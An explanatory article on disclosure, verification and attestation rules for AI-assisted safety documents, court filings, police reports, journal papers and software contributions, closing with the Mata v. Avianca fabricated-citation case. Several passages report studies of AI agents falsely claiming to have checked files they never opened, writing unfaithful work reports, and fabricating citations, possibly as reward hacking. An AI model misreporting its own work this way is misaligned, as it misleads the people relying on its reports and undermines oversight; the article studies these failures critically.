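# Disclosing and checking AI assistance in safety documents and audits

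## What safety documents are for and how AI-drafted text goes wrong

A safety-relevant document is one that other people rely on to decide whether something is safe or lawful. Examples include risk assessments, audit reports, regulatory filings, court briefs, and scientific papers used to make such decisions. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now help write many of these documents, and readers usually can't tell which parts a person checked. This has led to disagreement about what writers should disclose, who must check the text, and who is responsible when it is wrong.

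Safety documents and audit reports exist because the people who make decisions cannot check the facts themselves. A regulator is not at the plant for the pressure test, a judge did not see the accident, and a shareholder cannot count the stock in the warehouse. Each relies on a written account by someone who did look, and having to sign it gives that person a reason to be careful. In engineering, the most developed form is the safety case (or assurance case), a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AI developers write comparable documents about their own products. A system card describes a model's capabilities and safety tests at release, and a risk report is a developer's periodic argument about how much danger its models pose.

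### One risk assessment, from evidence to regulator

In a hypothetical case, a food company wants to start up an ammonia refrigeration plant at a new cold store. Ammonia is toxic, so the regulator wants a risk assessment first. An engineer walks the site, tests the gas detectors, and collects the valve manufacturer's data sheet and forty maintenance records from a sister plant. A safety adviser turns this material into a draft that lists each hazard, rates its likelihood and severity, and names the measures against it. A second engineer reviews the draft, the site director signs it, and an inspector at the regulator reads it and decides whether the plant can start up. The inspector sees only the twenty-page document, not the detectors, the maintenance records or the data sheet.

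AI can be used at each of these points. The engineer may have a model transcribe spoken notes or summarise the forty records. The adviser may have one write the whole draft. For example, ClawHub's *Health & Safety Risk Assessments (UK)*, an add-on for an AI agent, is advertised as producing "legally compliant" assessments from a plain English description, with a disclaimer that a competent person should review them. The second engineer may give the draft to an AI reviewer, meaning a language model that checks a document or judges another model's behaviour. The director, short of time, may sign on the basis of a model's summary. The inspector may also run the submission through a model, which is why *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) argues that US agencies need rigorous staff review of model output and procedures to ensure that it happens.

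Britain's Health and Safety Executive found over 250 current and potential uses of AI that could affect health and safety, including AI risk-assessment tools, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's summary, *How is AI used in the Health and Safety Executive's regulated sectors?* In aviation, the NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, quote a roadmap in which the Federal Aviation Administration expects AI to generate certification documents automatically. Tobin (2026), in *When AI Writes the Safety Policy, Who Owns the Mistake?*, warns of the compliance risks of unreviewed AI text. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, addressed such risks in a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab.

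Text is AI-drafted if a language model wrote the first version, however much people edited it afterwards. Work is AI-assisted if AI helped at any stage, including search, analysis, editing or drafting. The difference matters less for safety than it may seem. If a model summarises the forty records and leaves out the one failed valve test, an adviser who relies on that summary will leave it out too, even if they write every word themselves.

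### Four kinds of error

A fabricated citation is a reference to a case, paper or quotation that does not exist. In the cold store assessment, it might be an invented research report on ammonia leaks, with a number and year. Such references tend to look real. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an early test in which 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated, often with real authors' names attached to invented titles. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that even when models can search the web, 3–13% of the web addresses they give are invented. Fabricated citations are still the easiest error for a reader to catch, since a quick search will usually expose them.

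A misrepresented source, which is real but does not support the claim it is cited for, takes longer to find. The assessment might cite the manufacturer's data sheet for the valve's pressure limit when the figure belongs to a different valve on the same page. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, checked the citations in research reports by 14 models. For the leading commercial models, over 94% of the links worked and over 80% led to a page on the right topic, yet the page supported the specific claim in only 39–77% of cases. Many of these failures are partial. Among 4,649 real citations to biomedical sources in *OpenBioRQ* (2026), 37% fully supported the claim and another 47% supported part of it.

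The same thing happens with a document's own data. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numerical claims in papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. A check that only looks for the number somewhere in the files would have passed 87–95% of them.

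An omission is something the reader needed that the draft leaves out. For example, a draft might not mention that nobody carried out an emergency ventilation test the regulator requires. Medicine has the best counts, because auditors can compare an AI-drafted clinical note with a transcript of the consultation. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite three human audits in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. Evidence on risk documents is thinner. *HARNESS* (2025) tested a system of the same name that writes risk reports for hazardous work at the US Department of Energy, using a sample of twenty reports and a language model, GPT-4, as the grader. The system scored 5 out of 5 for accuracy and 3 for completeness, with some facility-specific risks missing.

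The last kind of error is a false report of a check. For example, the assessment states that the adviser reviewed all forty maintenance records, when a model did the review and opened only twenty-three. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files, for instance to vet a payments service before release, and compared each final message with the log of what the agent had opened. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. Of those incomplete reviews, 52.8% ended with an explicit claim of full coverage, and a further 27.5% did not mention the unread files. Runs with a false claim missed 58% of the planted defects, against 32% for runs that opened every file. The researchers designed the tasks to strain an agent's thoroughness, so the rates will not apply to easy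 work.

False claims also appear in ordinary use. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 work reports from real programming sessions. Two of the three commercial note-taking products that Fox and colleagues audited added physical examinations to the notes of telephone consultations, in the part that a clinician signs.

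Misreported actions may be a bigger problem than fabricated citations, which get most of the publicity. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted user accounts of agent failures and found that 10.3% involved misreported actions and 0.8% false references, though users can only report what they notice. Misreported actions are also the hardest of the four for an inspector to catch, because the only evidence against them is in logs that never leave the company.

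All four errors mean that a document doesn't match the evidence behind it. A document can also be wrong because of bad judgement. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), which the FRC, Britain's audit regulator, wrote for accounting firms, lists faulty reasoning and inconsistency alongside fabrication, omission and distortion.

### Why models make these errors and readers miss them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace invented facts to two stages of training. A model first learns the patterns in a huge body of text. It can learn spelling this way, but birthdays and the page numbers of obscure papers follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training favours guessing, because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing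 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average, and abstaining scores zero, so guessing is the better strategy whenever it has any chance of being right.

It is less certain whether rewards of this kind also cause fabricated citations. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to twelve open models at different stages of training. Fabrication rose from 4.8% in the raw text predictors to 56.7% after the training that turns them into assistants. Asking for sources, the obvious instruction to give a model drafting a safety document, made the assistants fabricate much more. But Naboulsi's verdict on rewards as the cause is "possibly, but not proven". The experiment did not vary the reward, and obedience to the instruction could produce the same pattern.

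False reports of checks may have a similar origin. If a grader sees only the final message, a model gets the same score for claiming to have read forty records as for reading them, and the claim takes no work. Smyth and colleagues offer this as an interpretation they did not test, though they note that OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. For omissions, the FRC points to vague requests and to the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. A model told only to "summarise" may shorten every part of a document equally, including the important parts.

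None of this is visible in the text, because a model's draft lacks the clumsy prose and garbled references that readers often take as signs of careless work. *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (Grossman, Grimm and Brown, 2023) explains that a model learns to match the style of its training text, and that adding a "not" or removing an "only" can change a sentence's legal meaning while hardly affecting how natural it sounds. Passing text through several models can make an error even harder to notice. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), an invented procedure passed through several agents, and the last one restated it in vaguer terms but kept the citations.

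An explanation doesn't guarantee that the conclusion is right either. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on hazard assessments from the car industry. The models often described the hazards plausibly but were poor at assigning the official risk class, with a best score of 0.26 out of 1. When the researchers told the models to set out their reasoning first, the share of hazardous cases they wrongly put in the class with no special safety requirements rose from 14.9% to 41.0%.

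Human reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Using an AI reviewer instead does not solve this, least of all for omissions. Fox and colleagues tested eight AI reviewer designs on pairs of clinical notes, one sound and one flawed, where guessing would score 0.5. The AI reviewers scored 0.79–0.94 when the flaw was something added or altered, and 0.50–0.63 when something was missing. The researchers attribute the lower scores to omissions leaving no text to point at.

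### Disclosure, verification and attestation

Rules on AI use draw on three duties. Disclosure means telling the reader that the writer used AI, and ideally which tool, for what purpose and what checking followed. Verification means checking the document's claims against outside sources or evidence, so rereading the draft for sense does not count. Attestation means that a named person signs a statement that the content is correct and is liable if it is not.

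Disclosure, verification and attestation can each be present without the other two. The web version of the FRC guidance has only disclosure. According to a notice at the top, an AI tool converted the text from PDF, no human has verified the result, and the FRC accepts no liability for anyone's reliance on it. This does little harm for a change of format, since the notice also points to the official PDF. Verification alone would occur if the second engineer at the cold store looked up every reference, compared every figure with the data sheet, opened all forty records, and passed on a corrected draft without putting a name on it or mentioning AI. The document would be right, but nobody would answer for it. Attestation alone occurs when a director signs without reading, or when lawyers file papers citing six decisions that did not exist, as in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case.

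The orders that Grossman and colleagues collected show that US judges who reacted to that case combined the duties in different ways. Judge Brantley Starr in Texas let lawyers certify either that no generative AI would draft their filings or that a human would check whatever it drafted. Judge Michael Baylson in Pennsylvania required lawyers to disclose any AI use and certify that every citation was accurate. Magistrate Judge Gabriel Fuentes in Illinois required them to name the tool and say how they used it, and otherwise relied on the signature that Rule 11 of the federal civil procedure rules already requires.

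### The dispute over disclosure

One camp holds that readers need to know about AI use to decide how hard to check, because they have limited time and focus on where errors seem likely. If an engineer writes by hand that a valve holds to 25 bar, the likely mistake is a misread line on a data sheet. If a model produces the same sentence, there may have been no data sheet at all, so a different check makes sense. Air University's *Disclosing and Citing Generative Artificial Intelligence in Air Force Writing* takes a strong version of this position, proposing a prominent notice of AI use, a certificate that the generated information is accurate, and a citation for each generated passage.

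The other camp replies that only correctness and responsibility matter, whatever the tool. Grossman, Grimm and Brown argue that a lawyer's signature already certifies a reasonable inquiry, so a lawyer who files an unchecked citation has broken the rule with or without an AI notice. Extra rules then create confusion about whether they cover a grammar checker or a legal database with an AI search box. They may also frighten people away from tools that make legal help cheaper, and EDRM's *Are We Choking the Golden Goose?*, by the retired judge Ralph Artigliere, raises a concern about undue stigma. Notices also stop distinguishing one document from another once nearly everyone uses AI, a problem that has grown since 2023.

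Disclosure adds little if signing a document reliably makes people check it, but otherwise the reader is the last safeguard and could use the warning. The reader's ability to check also matters. Grossman and colleagues were writing about courts, where a clerk can look up a case in minutes and the opposing side has good reason to look for mistakes. The inspector reading about the cold store has no opposing side, and no database records whether someone really tested the gas detectors. A signature alone therefore looks weak, but a bare notice of AI use would not help much either, since the inspector still would not know which sentences to doubt. Grossman and colleagues see no problem with requiring disclosure from people who represent themselves in court, so they seem to object more to duplicating professionals' duties than to disclosure itself.

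The safety-case specialist Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, distinguishes people who produce good cases because they struggle from those who do so despite struggling. If engineers notice hazards through this struggle, an AI-drafted assessment could be correct in every line and still have less thought behind it than the inspector assumes.

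## What laws, professional rules and journal policies require

In civil cases in US federal trial courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already requires anyone who files a paper to vouch for four things: that they have no improper purpose, such as harassing the other side; that their legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it; that their factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after more investigation; and that their denials are reasonable. The rule binds both lawyers and people who represent themselves, and judges can punish violations.

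Rule 11 therefore requires verification and attestation but not disclosure. The filer certifies only "to the best of the person's knowledge, information, and belief", after an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances". Judges do punish invented citations under Rule 11, but its text doesn't explicitly require that a cited case exist. According to The Law Reporters' *US Judge Urges Nationwide Rule to Curb Fake AI-generated Case Citations* (2026), Patty Barksdale, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, proposed that filers also certify that "the legal authorities exist and are accurately cited", and the federal committee on civil rules was due to consider the idea in October 2026. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that the judiciary's wider work on AI rules has stalled over burdens on litigators and how to define AI.

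### Standing orders from individual judges

Some judges have issued standing orders on AI, which are their own rules for the cases in their courtrooms. Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders* counted 23 by February 2024, from about 2% of federal trial judges.

One common form of order follows Judge Starr's in letting lawyers certify either that they used no AI or that a human checked what the AI drafted. *In re: Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, applies the second certificate to any AI-drafted language, "even if later edited by a human", and requires every citation to be real and to reflect what the source contains. The words about later editing matter because a lawyer who rewrites a model's paragraph may still keep a case the model invented. But a judge who receives the second certificate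 doesn't learn which paragraphs a model drafted.

Other judges' orders differ in the details. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* requires everyone who helped draft the filing to sign, so a junior lawyer who used a chatbot is responsible for it along with the partner. In southern Texas, Judge Olvera requires a person to check AI-drafted language against print law reports or traditional legal databases, which rules out checking it with a second chatbot, and northern Texas requires a disclosure on the first page (Yeary, 2026). The federal court in western North Carolina requires filers to certify that they did not use AI, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*, while another judge withdrew an AI order as unnecessary and slightly burdensome.

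In May 2026 a federal judge in Orlando imposed a much stricter rule, though only for one case. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Standing Order Requiring Disclosure of the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) requires every filing to include one of two certificates, word for word and under penalty of perjury. Filers who used AI must describe how they used it and swear that they read every cited case, while those who did not must swear to that and acknowledge a duty to read every cited case. With either certificate, the judge may treat a cited case that "does not reasonably stand for the cited proposition" as a breach of Rule 11, so the order covers misrepresented sources as well as invented ones. The judge can strike a filing that lacks the certificate and can refer a false statement for prosecution.

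The judge reasoned that AI makes a filing cheap to produce, but the court still has to spend public money finding out that a cited case doesn't exist. A court can therefore set a sanction higher than proper research would have cost.

Both certificates include the duty to read, so the question about AI mainly gives the judge more information. To ask it, the judge had to define AI. The definition excludes traditional use of Westlaw, LexisNexis or a search engine such as Google, and filers must resolve any doubt in favour of disclosure. UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) points out that legal databases have used AI to order their search results for decades, and many orders do not clearly distinguish this from generative AI. A cautious lawyer has good reason to choose the AI certificate every time, because overstating AI use carries little risk, while a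 wrong denial is a false statement under oath. If most lawyers do this, the judge learns only from the description that follows the certificate.

### Florida's statewide rule

One day after the Orlando order, the Supreme Court of Florida took the opposite approach. *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026) barred the state's courts from requiring AI disclosure or AI certificates. Courts in Broward and Miami-Dade counties had begun requiring disclosure of AI use in January (Marbut, 2026, *Courts have their eyes on artificial intelligence*), and other Florida courts had also issued orders. The justices called such orders reasonable but objected to the patchwork of rules they had created. Courts may still warn people about AI and about the penalties for inaccurate filings.

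In place of the local orders, the justices added one item to rule 2.515, which lists what a person represents by signing a court document. The signer now also represents that the legal authorities in the document "exist and are accurately cited". After notice and a hearing, a court can respond to a violation with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

The new words don't mention AI, but they are stricter than the text around them because they make no allowance for what the signer knew. Under Rule 2.515, the signer promises "good grounds" only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief", while the promise about authorities has no such qualifier. On a plain reading, a lawyer who honestly trusted a bad citation has still made a false representation. Barksdale's federal proposal borrows the Florida wording, but if the committee added it to Rule 11's list, the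 qualifier at the head of that list would presumably apply to the promise about authorities too.

"Accurately cited" could mean only that the case name, volume and page are right, or also that the case supports the point. On the narrow reading, the rule covers fabricated citations but not misrepresented sources. The new wording also doesn't cover factual claims, so a false claim that someone inspected a machine falls under the older, weaker promise of good grounds.

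### The appeals courts divide

In late 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed its own version of the two-option certificate. If lawyers used AI, a human had to review all generated text, "including all citations and legal analysis" (quoted in King & Spalding, *US Fifth Circuit Decides Against Its Proposed Rule Amendment on AI Use*, 2024). Many lawyers replied that they already had this duty. The court dropped the proposal in June 2024. Its *Court Decision on Proposed Rule* reminded lawyers that "'I used AI' will not be an excuse for an otherwise sanctionable offense."

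In November 2026, the Tenth Circuit in Denver adopted a rule on checking court filings, the first of its kind in a federal appeals court. When the court published a draft in September, its clerk, Chris Wolpert, accepted that lawyers already had to check their filings, but said the court kept seeing AI-assisted documents that their authors had not checked, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Reuters. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) reports that lawyers and self-represented parties will have to certify that a human verified all cited authorities and quotations. From January 2027, the court can treat the affected argument as waived, strike the document, or dismiss the appeal. Those penalties fall on the client as well as the lawyer, so clients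 may start asking how their lawyers check citations.

Some state courts have adopted or are considering rules on AI use in filings, while at least one federal court plans none. Connecticut's judges now require filers to independently verify any citations, authorities and evidence that generative AI produced, and threaten to end the cases of those who don't, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. A committee advising Pennsylvania's Supreme Court was weighing a verification rule in November 2026, as Altoona Mirror's *State may require court filers to verify AI citations* (2026) reported. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the federal judges in Alexandria, Virginia, plan no AI-specific orders but will punish fake citations.

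In California, Santa Clara County Superior Court's *General Court and Administration Local Rules* require anyone who submits *ex parte* material, which the judge considers without hearing the other side, to disclose any text, recordings or images that AI produced. Such material includes affidavits for search warrants and requests for restraining orders. Like the cold store inspector, a judge reading a warrant affidavit has no opposing side to test it.

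### Police reports in California

California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, is unusual in requiring a record as well as a notice and a signature. The text in AGORA's *California SB 524* requires every law enforcement agency to have a policy for official reports that AI wrote in whole or in part. The report must name each AI program and include the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The notice can go on each page or in the body of the report. The officer who prepared the report must sign to verify that they reviewed it and that its facts "are true and correct", without limiting this to the best of their knowledge.

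The agency must then keep the first draft, defined as the version that AI alone produced, for as long as it keeps the final report. It must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which video or audio footage went into the report. The draft does not count as the officer's statement, which presumably stops a defence lawyer from treating an AI mistake as the officer's earlier, contradictory account.

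The notice alone doesn't show how much of a report a model wrote, because "either fully or in part" covers both an entire report and a single sentence. The saved draft is more useful. Suppose a model listening to body-camera audio attributes a threat to the wrong man, and the officer signs the report unchanged. A defence lawyer who obtains the footage, the draft and the final version can see where the error came from and that the officer left it in. An unchanged draft doesn't prove carelessness, since the officer may have checked every line and found it correct. A record of how the officer reviewed the draft would help settle this, but the statute requires only that the audit trail include the user's identity and the footage. The California Legislature's *Law enforcement agencies* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, notes that amendments narrowed the audit trail before passage.

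SB 524 sets no penalty for an agency that breaks the law by having no policy. It also doesn't fine anyone for an unlabelled report or make the report inadmissible in court. The California Public Defenders Association sponsored the bill. Its director, Kate Chatfield, argued in a California State Senate press release that police narratives too often "become the default truth", even when they contain errors. That argument also applies to reports that officers write themselves, which SB 524 does not cover.

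### Journal policies

Most scientific journals bar AI from authorship and require authors to disclose its use. Manusights' *Journal AI Policies in 2026* (2026) covers 49 policies governing 100 journals. Forty-five bar AI from authorship, and the other four don't mention it. Forty-four require authors to disclose AI use, three request disclosure only for AI used in the research itself, and one requires no disclosure. Manusights sells manuscript checks, so it benefits if authors find the rules daunting, but it links each entry to the publisher's own page.

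Authors are responsible for a paper, so the ban on AI authors means a person must vouch for every sentence a model wrote. Most of the policies also expect a disclosure to cover the tool, the task and the human check. JAMA Network, which publishes medical journals, requires the tool's name, version and manufacturer, the dates of use and a description of what it did. PLOS requires authors to explain how they checked the output, which is more helpful to readers deciding what to trust.

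The policies differ most on language editing. PLOS requires disclosure of AI-generated code but not of polishing, IEEE's rule does not cover editing and grammar help, and Elsevier exempts spelling and grammar checkers. The American Chemical Society requires authors to disclose all AI use. Exempting spelling is sensible, but asking a model to "improve the language" of a discussion section can easily change a claim. If a model changes "may reduce" to "reduces", readers of a PLOS paper need not be told that AI edited the sentence.

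Even journals that require the same disclosure differ on where it should go. Of the 49 policies, 31 call for it in the methods section, 20 in the acknowledgements and nine in a separate declaration, with some naming more than one place. The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* requires every manuscript to include a paragraph on AI, with a set statement if the authors used none. In most other journals, when a paper doesn't mention AI, readers can't tell whether the authors used it.

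Twenty-nine policies bar peer reviewers from uploading a manuscript to an AI tool, and seven more allow it only under conditions, such as using an approved or secure tool. These rules seem to be mostly about confidentiality, but they also limit how much of a journal's outside review a model can do. *eLife* is more permissive and lets reviewers use generative AI if they disclose it.

### Open-source software projects

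Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer changes to, have tried a wider range of rules than courts or journals. Their volunteer maintainers receive many AI-written contributions and have limited time to review them. In *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, Hora and Robbes (2026) examined 1,000 of the most popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub and found 118 with a policy on AI contributions. Of these, 92 allow AI-assisted work and 26 discourage it.

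By their count, 60 of the 118 policies require disclosure and 88 require a human in the loop, meaning a person who reviews the work and takes responsibility for it. The disclosure count is probably a little high, because one of their examples of a requirement is the policy of Electron, a toolkit for desktop apps, and that policy only encourages disclosure. Other policies apply to "significant" or "substantial" AI use without saying how much that is.

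More software projects require a human to take responsibility for AI-assisted work than require disclosure, and the strictest require that person to understand the work. Ghostty, a terminal program, requires contributors to disclose the tool and the extent of its use, and turns away anyone who can't explain their changes without AI help. This goes further than the court rules, because a contributor has to know how the code works, while a lawyer can satisfy Florida's rule by looking up each case. Maintainers can test a contributor's understanding by asking questions, but a regulator reading a finished assessment may never speak to the person who prepared it.

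Four policies state that contributors need not disclose AI use. ClickHouse, a database project, compares AI to a keyboard, and the maintainers of goose, an AI agent, say it would be odd if contributors had not used one. This view is easier to take with software than with a risk assessment, because maintainers can read and test code whatever wrote it. The usual penalty for not disclosing AI use is also mild. Projects may close the contribution, and FastAPI's maintainers warn that they may block accounts that submit low-quality AI-generated work.

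### Banks and AI developers

The FRC's guidance for accounting firms is specifically about generative and agentic AI. US bank regulators revised their guidance on model risk in 2026 but excluded both kinds of AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", according to Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Model risk is the danger that a bank relies on a faulty model, for example one that misjudges which borrowers will default. Banks manage it by documenting their models, logging material problems and fixing them.

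Because of this exclusion, if a bank has a language model write the validation report on its credit model, the guidance covers the credit model but not the language model. General law still applies, and a person who knowingly lies to a federal agency can commit a crime even if an AI drafted the statement. But because that crime requires knowledge, a manager who signed an AI draft without reading it may be able to say they did not know it was false.

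AI developers also face checks that concern processes and access more than how documents are written. AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, gives outside evaluators a checklist for showing that they worked with enough independence, access and transparency. According to Bodkin and colleagues, it covers access to the AI system, data and documentation, but does not require access to the code, the development process or the people involved. An evaluator could therefore meet the standard without being able to ask an engineer whether anyone had read the test logs behind a system card.

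Anthropic and OpenAI also hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Auditors check that management processes exist, not whether staff understand the work that passes through them. Bodkin and colleagues found no published scheme that requires developers of the most advanced AI to prove, as a condition of continuing, that the responsible people understand what they are building. The most demanding scheme they found, a set of proposed assurance levels, would let auditors interview staff about how processes work in practice. Other industries, including nuclear power, do certify people's knowledge.

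### The rules side by side

| Rule | Disclosure | Verification | Attestation | Record | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Rule 11 | None | Reasonable inquiry | Filer, to the best of their knowledge | None | Sanctions |
| U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, order in one case | Whether and how the filer used AI | Filer reads every case | Certificate under penalty of perjury | None | Filing struck; sanctions; possible prosecution |
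| Supreme Court of Florida, rule 2.515 | None, and local courts may not require it | Implied by the signature | Signer, that authorities exist and are accurately cited | None | Reprimand up to dismissal |
| Tenth Circuit, as reported by Henderson | Through the certificate | A human checks authorities and quotations | Certificate | None reported | Argument waived; filing struck; appeal dismissed; fees |
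| California SB 524 | Notice and name of each program | Officer reviews the report | Officer, that the facts are true | First draft, user and footage | None in the statute |
| 49 journal policies in Manusights | Required by 44 | Many expect an account of the human check | Human authors only | No common rule | Correction or retraction |
| 118 software policies in Hora and Robbes | Required by 60 | Human in the loop required by 88 | Contributor takes responsibility | Sometimes a note attached to the code change | Contribution closed; account blocked |

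### Tool-neutral and AI-specific rules

Florida's rule applies in the same way whatever produced the text, which fits the argument of Grossman, Grimm and Brown. It therefore also covers cases invented by a person. The rule doesn't need to define AI, whereas the Orlando judge needed a list of exempt products to do so and many software projects rely on words like "significant". An article in The Texas Lawbook warned that the Fifth Circuit's proposal would invite satellite litigation, in which the parties fight about a side issue instead of the case. Grimm, a retired federal judge, called the Fifth Circuit's decision to drop the proposal a "wise choice" in Law360's *Law Scholars Hope 5th Circuit Decision Deters More AI Rules*.

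The obvious reply is that the Tenth Circuit received fake citations while the general duty to check was in force. People may need a reminder when they sign. The Orlando judge had this in mind, writing that the order should bring about every filer's "inescapable recognition" of Rule 11. A reminder doesn't have to mention AI, though. Florida's new wording draws every signer's attention to whether the cited cases exist, and the state's courts can still warn people about chatbots.

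There is little evidence so far on which approach works better. Henderson reports that Damien Charlotin, a French data consultant who tracks court cases involving invented citations, found fewer of them worldwide in 2026. He credits greater awareness and better models. AI-specific rules and press coverage of sanctions may both have raised awareness, but a worldwide total doesn't show how much each contributed. Counting invented citations in Florida and in the Tenth Circuit before and after the change could provide a clearer comparison in a year or so.

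The argument for AI-specific rules is stronger for facts that the reader cannot check, such as whether the cold store adviser read all forty maintenance records. A promise that the assessment is true, whatever tools were used, would cover a false claim about those records, but the regulator would have no evidence to enforce it. SB 524 addresses this by requiring the agency to keep the model's draft and identify the footage it was based on. Santa Clara's rule does less because it gives the judge a warning but no record.

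Supporters of tool-neutral rules can answer that a record-keeping duty needn't mention AI. A regulator could require every company to keep its test results, a log of which records someone opened, and the name of whoever checked each claim. That would also catch a human adviser who skipped seventeen of the forty records and claimed to have read them all. This seems right for most of what an inspector would want to see, except the first draft. Requiring people to save every version of everything they write would be a heavy burden, while saving a model's output takes almost no effort and shows what the signer had in front of them.

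The wording of the signed statement may matter more than whether the rule mentions AI. A promise made "to the best of my knowledge" is easiest to keep by not checking, although Rule 11 guards against this by requiring a reasonable inquiry. Florida removed the qualifier for citations, which is fair because a lawyer can check them all. Removing it would be harsh on a site director vouching for a valve test that someone else carried out. The director could instead sign a statement of who ran the test, when, and where the result is kept, all of which they can confirm before signing.

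## Court decisions on fabricated citations

In 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because Mata had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs such claims. His lawyers needed precedents showing that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel reconstructed what they did next from their testimony and a record of their ChatGPT prompts.

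### Mata v. Avianca, step by step

Steven Schwartz did the research, although he was not admitted to practise in that federal court. His firm worked mostly in state courts, and its legal database subscription gave limited access to federal cases. He had heard of ChatGPT from the press and from family, and thought it was a kind of super search engine. He first asked it to argue that the defendant's bankruptcy paused the time limit for suing, and it gave a general answer that cited no cases. He then asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases, and the chatbot, Castel wrote, "complied by making them up". Naboulsi later found the same pattern in an experiment.

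Schwartz searched for one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and could not find it, but Castel could not tell whether Schwartz searched before the first filing or only before a later one. Peter LoDuca, a colleague who could practise in that court, signed the filing on 1 March 2023 under penalty of perjury. He had read it for flow and grammar but had not opened any of the cases, because he trusted Schwartz, with whom he had worked for over 25 years. LoDuca swore that the filing was true and correct, but not that he had read each case, a statement the Orlando order now requires.

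Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and that the few they had found did not support Mata's points. Schwartz and LoDuca did not withdraw the filing. Castel searched for the cases himself, also without success, and in April ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca got more time by falsely claiming to be on vacation, though Schwartz was the one away. On 25 April LoDuca filed an affidavit that Schwartz had written. It included excerpts of the cases, and these excerpts had also come from ChatGPT.

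Any careful reader would have been suspicious of the *Varghese* excerpt. It starts with Susan Varghese suing over a death, then turns to Anish Varghese, who had missed an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". It also cites other cases that do not exist and real ones that are irrelevant to the point.

The lawyers first admitted using ChatGPT on 25 May, after Castel had ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not face sanctions. Schwartz wrote that he had used it to "supplement" his research, but conceded at a hearing that he had found nothing useful elsewhere. He also gave two accounts of screenshots in which ChatGPT's output stated that *Varghese* was real, saying first that the output had misled him and later that it had confirmed his suspicion that ChatGPT was unreliable.

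In June 2023 Judge Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also ordered them to write to their client, Mata, and to every judge whose name appeared on a false opinion. Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, and wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's lawyers questioned the citations. The delay mattered because Rule 11 covers "later advocating" a paper as well as signing it.

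### How the record grew

Damien Charlotin, who teaches law and data analysis in Paris, was lecturing on the limits of language models in April 2025 when he realised that there was little data on cases like Mata's. He started a public list of court decisions, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reported that by December 2025 the list held 712 cases and he was adding five or six a day. Charlotin's continually updated database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, held 1,522 cases at the end of May 2026. Robert gave the total as 2,334 on 23 November.

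Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October, when it had 2,184 entries. The United States accounted for 1,492 of them, or 68%. Of the US entries, 885 involved people representing themselves, 587 lawyers, and about 20 others such as expert witnesses. US entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

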